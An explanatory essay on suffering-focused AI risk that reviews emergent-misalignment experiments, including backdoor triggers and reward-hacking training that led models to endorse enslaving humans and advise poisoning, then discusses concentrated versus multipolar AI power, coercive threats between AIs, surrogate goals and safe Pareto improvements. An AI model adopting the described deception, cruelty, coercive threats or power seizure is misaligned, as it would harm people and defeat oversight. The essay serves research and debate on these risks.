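The best-known experiment in this field is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They gave language models extra training on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked them questions unrelated to code. Some models answered that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. In some cases, up to half of the responses were misaligned, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, although every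 model also behaved well some of the time.

The control experiments suggest that the models learned something about the assistant's character from the code. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. The code was still insecure, but the assistant no longer seemed to be deceiving anyone. In another version, models learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. These models also gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the problem.

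Later work found the same effect with much milder material. One researcher trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on statements that expressed a liking for unpopular music, architecture and similar things. Nothing in the training examples was harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the original test questions on average. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

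These results suggest that malicious AI may be more likely than Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument implies. They argue that an AI with the reverse of our values is very unlikely because there are so many possible goals. That reasoning fits an AI whose goals are arbitrary, but a model trained on human writing has already learned what villains are like, and a narrow change in training can apparently bring out something similar. Still, a model that gives cruel answers is very far from one that pursues the goal of filling space with suffering.

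The Center on Long-Term Risk has also tested a way to prevent the effect, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025). Researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove it afterwards. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English after the instruction was removed. This probably works because the instruction already explains the trait, so training changes the model's general character less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, though the models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions.

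With this method, prompts similar to the training instruction can also bring the trait back, and the model can lose some of the traits its developers wanted. A newer method replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that already has the bad trait. Researchers attach it during training and then remove it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes a case where the aim was to teach a model to use academic sources without also teaching it to give harmful medical advice. Across nine setups and five families of models, the adapters offered some better trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, and they left fewer hidden triggers. The size of the improvement is uncertain, and versions that kept more of the good traits generally suppressed the bad ones less.

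Both methods require someone to know which trait to suppress. Tan and colleagues found that only instructions that matched the trait worked. This seriously limits the methods' use for suffering-focused purposes, because a developer who expected training to make an AI sadistic would probably not train it that way.

It is also unclear whether these models take on a villain's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a questionnaire about moral values to compare models trained on insecure code with ordinary models playing eight toxic characters. The characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, while their scores on other values rose, and none of the eight characters matched their scores. The paper interprets this as the breakdown of the normal assistant character rather than a switch to an evil one.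 The result doesn't rule out a malicious character, because a questionnaire measures a model's stated values, which may differ from its behavior. If the paper's interpretation is right, methods that suppress one bad character may miss part of the problem.

*A case for model persona research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls its approach "a bit of a bet" because the first very powerful systems may not resemble today's. Language models get much of their character from imitating people, but developers increasingly train them by rewarding success at long tasks. This could replace their human-like traits with whatever works best, or with motives no person has ever had. The experiments also measure misalignment as a whole, so an answer that favours AI rule counts the same as one that delights in hurting someone, though the second matters far more for s-risks. Someone deciding whether to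 fund this work should ask how often models show cruelty that serves no other goal, and whether it persists after the kind of training future systems will receive.

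## Deciding whether AI power should be concentrated or spread out

Work on an AI's goals or character doesn't determine how many powerful systems there will be or who will control them. In a *unipolar* world, one actor or AI system holds decisive power, while in a *multipolar* world, several do. Someone who thinks that a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction need not favor spreading power out, because rival AI systems could also cause vast suffering by fighting or threatening each other.

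Suppose Ines and Tom both give suffering ten times the weight of happiness, and agree that either a tyranny or a war between AIs would create 100 units of suffering. Ines puts the chance of tyranny at 10% if one project takes control, and the chance of such a war at 4% if several powers share control. She would rather spread power, because that means 4 units of expected suffering instead of 10. Tom puts the same chances at 3% and 8%, so he would rather have one project in control. If both gave suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness, each danger would count a hundred times as much, but neither of them would change their preference.

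### Rulers whom nobody can stop

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a cruel or vengeful AI could cause vast suffering if it had enough power to keep others from interfering. The same is true of a human ruler, and if one party controlled everything, nobody would be able to interfere.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask how a malevolent person might end up in charge. They describe malevolence using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others without moral concern), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a callous lack of guilt), and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Many people have these traits to a slight degree, and Althaus and Baumann worry about the few who score very high. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing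 his victims.

People like this may reach high office more often than chance would suggest, because Machiavellians and narcissists crave power and their traits may help them win it. Such an advantage adds up over repeated contests. If 1% of people are malevolent, and they are three times as likely as others to get through each round of a competition for power, they would make up about 21% of those left after three rounds. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that giving one organisation ultimate power would intensify the struggle inside it, which favours ruthless people.

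Althaus and Baumann admit the evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and extremist ideologies or political instability might explain the disasters better than any leader's personality. Some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Gorbachev, had much more benign effects.

Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for powerful positions, but today's tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. The most dangerous people may also have enough self-control to avoid prison and psychiatrists. It would therefore be hard to know whether the leaders of a single AI project could be trusted.

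This analysis also counts against a world of several powers. Malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats and take risks, and less interested in peaceful bargains, so a malevolent leader of just one great power could start a catastrophic conflict.

An AI that held all the power could do enormous harm just by being indifferent, because nobody could make it stop using programs that suffer. A compassionate AI with the same power could forbid such programs everywhere.

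### One AI or a hundred

Suppose each new AI has a 1% chance of being sadistic. If one AI takes control, there is a 1% chance that a sadist controls everything. If a hundred AIs take equal shares, the chance that at least one is sadistic is about 63%, but on average sadists control 1% of the resources. The expected amount of cruelty is the same in both cases if every AI does as it likes with its share.

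A cautious person would prefer to spread power among a hundred AIs, because it is almost impossible that all of them will be sadistic. Someone who wants above all to avoid any extreme suffering would prefer to give power to a single AI, which has a 99% chance of not being a sadist. Spreading power reduces the expected cruelty only if the other AIs would restrain a sadist, and increases it if the sadist can extract resources from them by making threats.

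The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar example to argue for a multipolar world. They compare a single superintelligent AI that has a 10% chance of sharing human values with a large population of AIs, 10% of which share them. They think humanity would be safer with the large population, because the friendly AIs would advocate for humans, and because humans could join coalitions as small countries do. They concede that lasting war between the AIs could make the single AI the safer choice.

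That argument is reasonable for human survival, which might require only a few powerful, friendly AIs. It is less convincing for suffering, because the unfriendly AIs would still control nine-tenths of the resources and could mistreat any minds they created.

### How rival AIs could cause suffering

AIs may be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, for instance by handing a negotiation to another program with fixed instructions that the other side can inspect. That could make promises more reliable, but it could also make disputes impossible to settle. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

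Competition could also favor AIs that care less about the minds they use as workers. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One avoids using programs that suffer and grows by 9.5% a year, while the other uses them and grows by 10%. After a thousand years, the first AI would have about 1% of their combined resources. The effect would be much smaller if growth ended sooner, for example because they had already divided up everything within reach, or if both agreed to treat these minds by the same standard.

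Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the first published proposal for surrogate goals, treats threats as an important source of deliberately caused suffering. A threat to create suffering works only against someone who cares about that suffering. Suppose a compassionate AI controls 100 units of resources and a rival demands 30 of them. If the compassionate AI refuses, the rival will spend 5 units of its own creating minds in agony, which the compassionate AI considers as bad as losing 200 units.

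The AI loses 30 by giving in, so giving in is the better choice if the chance that the rival will carry out the threat is above 30/200, or 15%. If the AI cared ten times as much about suffering, it would have reason to give in at any chance above 1.5%. If it held a lexical threshold view and the agony was beyond the threshold, it might give in however small the chance. An AI indifferent to suffering would lose nothing by refusing, so the rival would have no reason to threaten it in this way.

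The compassionate AI might still refuse, because it thinks the rival is bluffing or because giving in would invite more threats. Suppose it gives in 60% of the time, and the rival carries out the threat every other time. The compassionate AI's expected loss is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 200 = 98 units, and the rival's expected gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16. Carrying out the threat accounts for 80 of the 98 units and leaves the rival worse off too.

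### Giving threats a harmless target

The compassionate AI could reduce this loss by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that gives threats a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann coined the name in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

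In the example, the AI might start to care as much about the rival burning 5 units of fuel in empty space as it does about the minds in agony. The rival can then threaten to burn the fuel instead. This threat would take the same resources to carry out and be just as likely to succeed.

| | Rival threatens to create minds in agony | Rival threatens to burn fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate AI gives in (60%) | It loses 30 and the rival gains 30 | It loses 30 and the rival gains 30 |
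| Compassionate AI refuses (40%) | It loses 200 and the rival loses 5 | It loses nothing and the rival loses 5 |
| Expected result for the compassionate AI | −98 | −18 |
| Expected result for the rival | +16 | +16 |

The table measures the compassionate AI's losses by its original values, which don't include the fuel. The rival has the same bargaining power as before and does equally well, but nobody suffers if the talks fail. To give the rival a reason to switch to the harmless threat, the compassionate AI could give in to that threat slightly more often. If it gave in 61% of the time, the rival's expected gain would rise to 16.35, while the compassionate AI's expected loss would still be only 18.3.

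The change is a *safe Pareto improvement* because it leaves neither party worse off, no matter how often the AI would have given in. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair or who would have won. DiGiovanni's other main example is a simulated war. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining breaks down, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. Single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, is a historical precedent.

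*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In the paper's version, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Before driving, they write down their choices and bind themselves to rules that turn these into real moves and payments. If both write "dare", each then gets −2 on average instead of −9. A driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, two who swerve get 4 each instead of 3, and a driver who dares alone still gets 5. Since the strategic choice has the same structure as before, each driver should choose as they would have anyway.

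The agreement makes failure less harmful, but the drivers still crash five times in twelve when both write "dare", which gives the average of −2. An agreement of this kind between AIs could therefore still lead to some suffering.

### When surrogate goals fail

The rival has to believe that the compassionate AI cares about the harmless target. If the rival suspects that the AI would give in to the threat to burn fuel only 40% of the time, that threat is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 9 to the rival. The threat to create minds in agony is still worth 16, so the rival would go back to that one. The suspicion would be reasonable, because the AI's makers lose nothing they care about when the rival burns fuel, so they might be tempted to tell the AI to refuse more often.

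The two sides may not know enough about each other. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener who knows better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out a threat, for instance through damage to its reputation or retaliation by others. Suppose that other powers would punish the rival for creating minds in agony, which raises its loss from carrying out that threat from 5 to 50. Its expected gain is then 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2, so it makes no threat. Burning fuel would provoke nobody, so threatening to do that would still have an expected gain of 16. A surrogate goal would then attract a threat that the rival wouldn't otherwise have made, and the compassionate AI would lose an expected 18 units.

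A sadistic rival is harder to deflect, because it wants to carry out the threat. If the agony were worth 20 units to it, the cruel threat would be worth 24, and the compassionate AI would have to give in to the harmless threat about 83% of the time to make that threat as attractive. Giving in that often would still be much better than losing 98. But nothing would deflect a rival that wanted only the compassionate AI's loss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no improvements exist when each side's gain is always the other's loss, even if outside parties are willing to take bets on the outcome.

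Parties may also refuse to take part. DiGiovanni gives three reasons:

- They may expect the other side to make higher demands once conflict costs less.
- They may expect an opponent who stays out of the agreement to treat their willingness to join as weakness.
- They may insist on different improvements, and so recreate the original dispute.

One solution to the problem of rising demands is to join an agreement only if the other side would make the same demands either way. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a *renegotiation* agreement, both make the same demands as before, but if the demands are incompatible, each proposes that they fight for control without the device. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni,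 Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate in this way. Under certain assumptions, each party prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. For the compassionate AI, this would limit the loss to 30 instead of 200. One assumption, which may be false, is that parties don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

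Even a perfect surrogate goal would not help minds that an indifferent AI mistreats for profit, because surrogate goals only deflect threats and nobody is using these minds' suffering as a threat.

### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted models to give in to both threats equally often.

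Simply instructing the models worked poorly, but extra training and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked well. In the first prompt, the model judges whether a threat is of the harmless kind. In the second, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the rewritten version without knowing that the real threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In other situations where someone might burn money, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model.

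The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, and let them only give in or refuse. A real target could also fight back or call on allies, and it would then be unclear which response to a harmless threat matched the response to a real one. Some models at first refused every threat, and some gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to write instructions to get more varied behaviour. The results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a hostile AI would believe the model does so and choose the harmless kind.

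The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, published in April 2026, starts from the concern that AIs or their makers could accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. He imagines a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed every human, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would solve the problem with little downside.

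The agenda has three parts. The first tests whether current models recommend commitments that would rule such agreements out, including when a user asks for them. The second studies when parties would refuse to take part, so that the Center can advise AI companies. The third prepares AI systems to help with the research, although in the staff's experience current models are mostly poor at reasoning about it.

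By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide to this work, gives a starting method, next steps, and a rough idea of which answers are unambiguously bad. According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unclear how much current models reveal about future ones.

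### Four ways to distribute AI power

Governments and AI companies could aim for one leading project, a balance among several powers, an international slowdown, or openly released models that anyone can run. Each could prevent some kinds of suffering and make others more likely.

If a single leading AI project succeeded, it could end threats between rivals and forbid cruelty everywhere, but trying to create one could start a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. Losing control is especially worrying from a suffering-focused view because it could leave an indifferent AI in charge of the future.

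A balance among several powers leaves someone able to resist a tyrant, but it depends on those powers finding ways to settle disputes. Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to work on alignment and bargaining. It would also require inspecting computer chips and data centres, and an authority strong enough to enforce the slowdown everywhere might become the tyrant people feared.

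Openly releasing AI models makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI and lets many outsiders look for faults. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and if models can feel, a sadist could torment them in private. Open release might also make extinction more likely. A strict negative utilitarian could count that as a reason for open release, although a catastrophe might instead leave survivors or AIs in a worse world.

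How the four options rank depends on both values and forecasts. In the following example, the figures are invented, and the two forecasts differ only in how much suffering they expect:

| Strategy | Expected happiness | Expected suffering if tyranny is the greater danger | Expected suffering if conflict is the greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading project | 400 | 50 | 20 |
| Balance among several powers | 350 | 20 | 50 |
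| International slowdown | 370 | 30 | 15 |
| Open release | 250 | 25 | 60 |

A classical utilitarian would choose the leading project under either forecast, because it has the highest expected happiness and the differences in suffering are comparatively small. But that choice is sensitive to the happiness estimate. If the project were likely to lead to a mediocre society, and its expected happiness fell to 360, the slowdown would be better under both forecasts.

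Someone with a k of 10 would choose the balance of powers if tyranny is the greater danger, because it scores +150 and the leading project scores −100. If conflict is the greater danger, they would choose the slowdown, which scores +220 while the balance scores −150. Someone with a k of 100 would make the same two choices, and so would a strict negative utilitarian. Someone with a lexical threshold view who tries to minimise expected suffering beyond the threshold would also make them, if all the suffering in the table is beyond it.

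Under the Asymmetry, the happiness of future people counts for nothing, so the long-term comparison again depends only on suffering. Someone with this view would still care about the lives of people alive today, which gives them an extra reason to avoid strategies that risk war. In this example, once the weight on suffering, k, is above about 6, the forecast matters more than the exact value of k.

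### Fear of tyranny and fear of conflict

People who most fear permanent tyranny often oppose any global control of AI, even to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that survivors can rebuild after a war, but a world government with advanced AI might never fall because there would be no foreign armies left to defeat it. Caplan's warning about world government is an early version of this argument. They may accept a higher risk of war to keep any tyranny temporary.

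People who fear conflict more than concentrated power doubt that rivalry between AIs would resemble past rivalries. Rendall and colleagues note that a country can count its rival's missiles but not easily measure its AI, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Automated weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis. Threats of cruelty might also become more effective if AIs could create minds to torment. And a war could end with one victor and no rivals. The world would then have a permanent ruler anyway, one who gained power by winning a war.

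The second argument is a serious problem for anyone who treats rivalry as a safeguard. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that an attempt to gain global control could itself cause the war, since rivals who expected to lose everything would have reason to attack first. Because each danger can lead to the other, agreements among several powers are more attractive than either a race for control or unrestrained rivalry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's broad recommendations include stable political institutions that encourage compromise, which don't require a single ruler.

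### The facts in dispute

People disagree about whether a balance of AI powers is possible at all. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI to become powerful enough attacks the others as soon as it can. It ends up alone if it can prepare its attack in less time than its lead plus the time the next AI needs to prepare a defence. In one of their examples, the lead is on average ten times as long as the attack takes to prepare, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, preparing the attack takes twice as long as the lead and preparing the defence takes only a fifth as long, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Someone who expects a long lead should worry less about how a balance would work and more about who is ahead or how to shorten the lead.

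People also disagree about how a sole ruler would behave. Elections, courts and divided authority might limit a leading project's power, or its leaders might use AI to escape those limits. If the ruler were an AI, its behavior would depend on whether its makers had succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, and on whether those goals included concern for every mind that can suffer.

The danger of conflict depends on whether capable AIs would find peaceful agreements without help. If they usually would, a multipolar world is much safer than human history suggests. If they lock in incompatible demands before reaching an agreement, or some of them are spiteful, such a world could be far worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general, but had not published the results when it reviewed its work in 2025.

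The case for a slowdown depends on whether countries can enforce one without creating a world authority. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries. If rival governments could inspect each other's data centres and each remained free to withdraw, people who fear tyranny would have much less reason to object. But if a slowdown could last only under one body with the power to search and punish anywhere, they would have to decide whether the extra time was worth the risk that this body would never give up its power.
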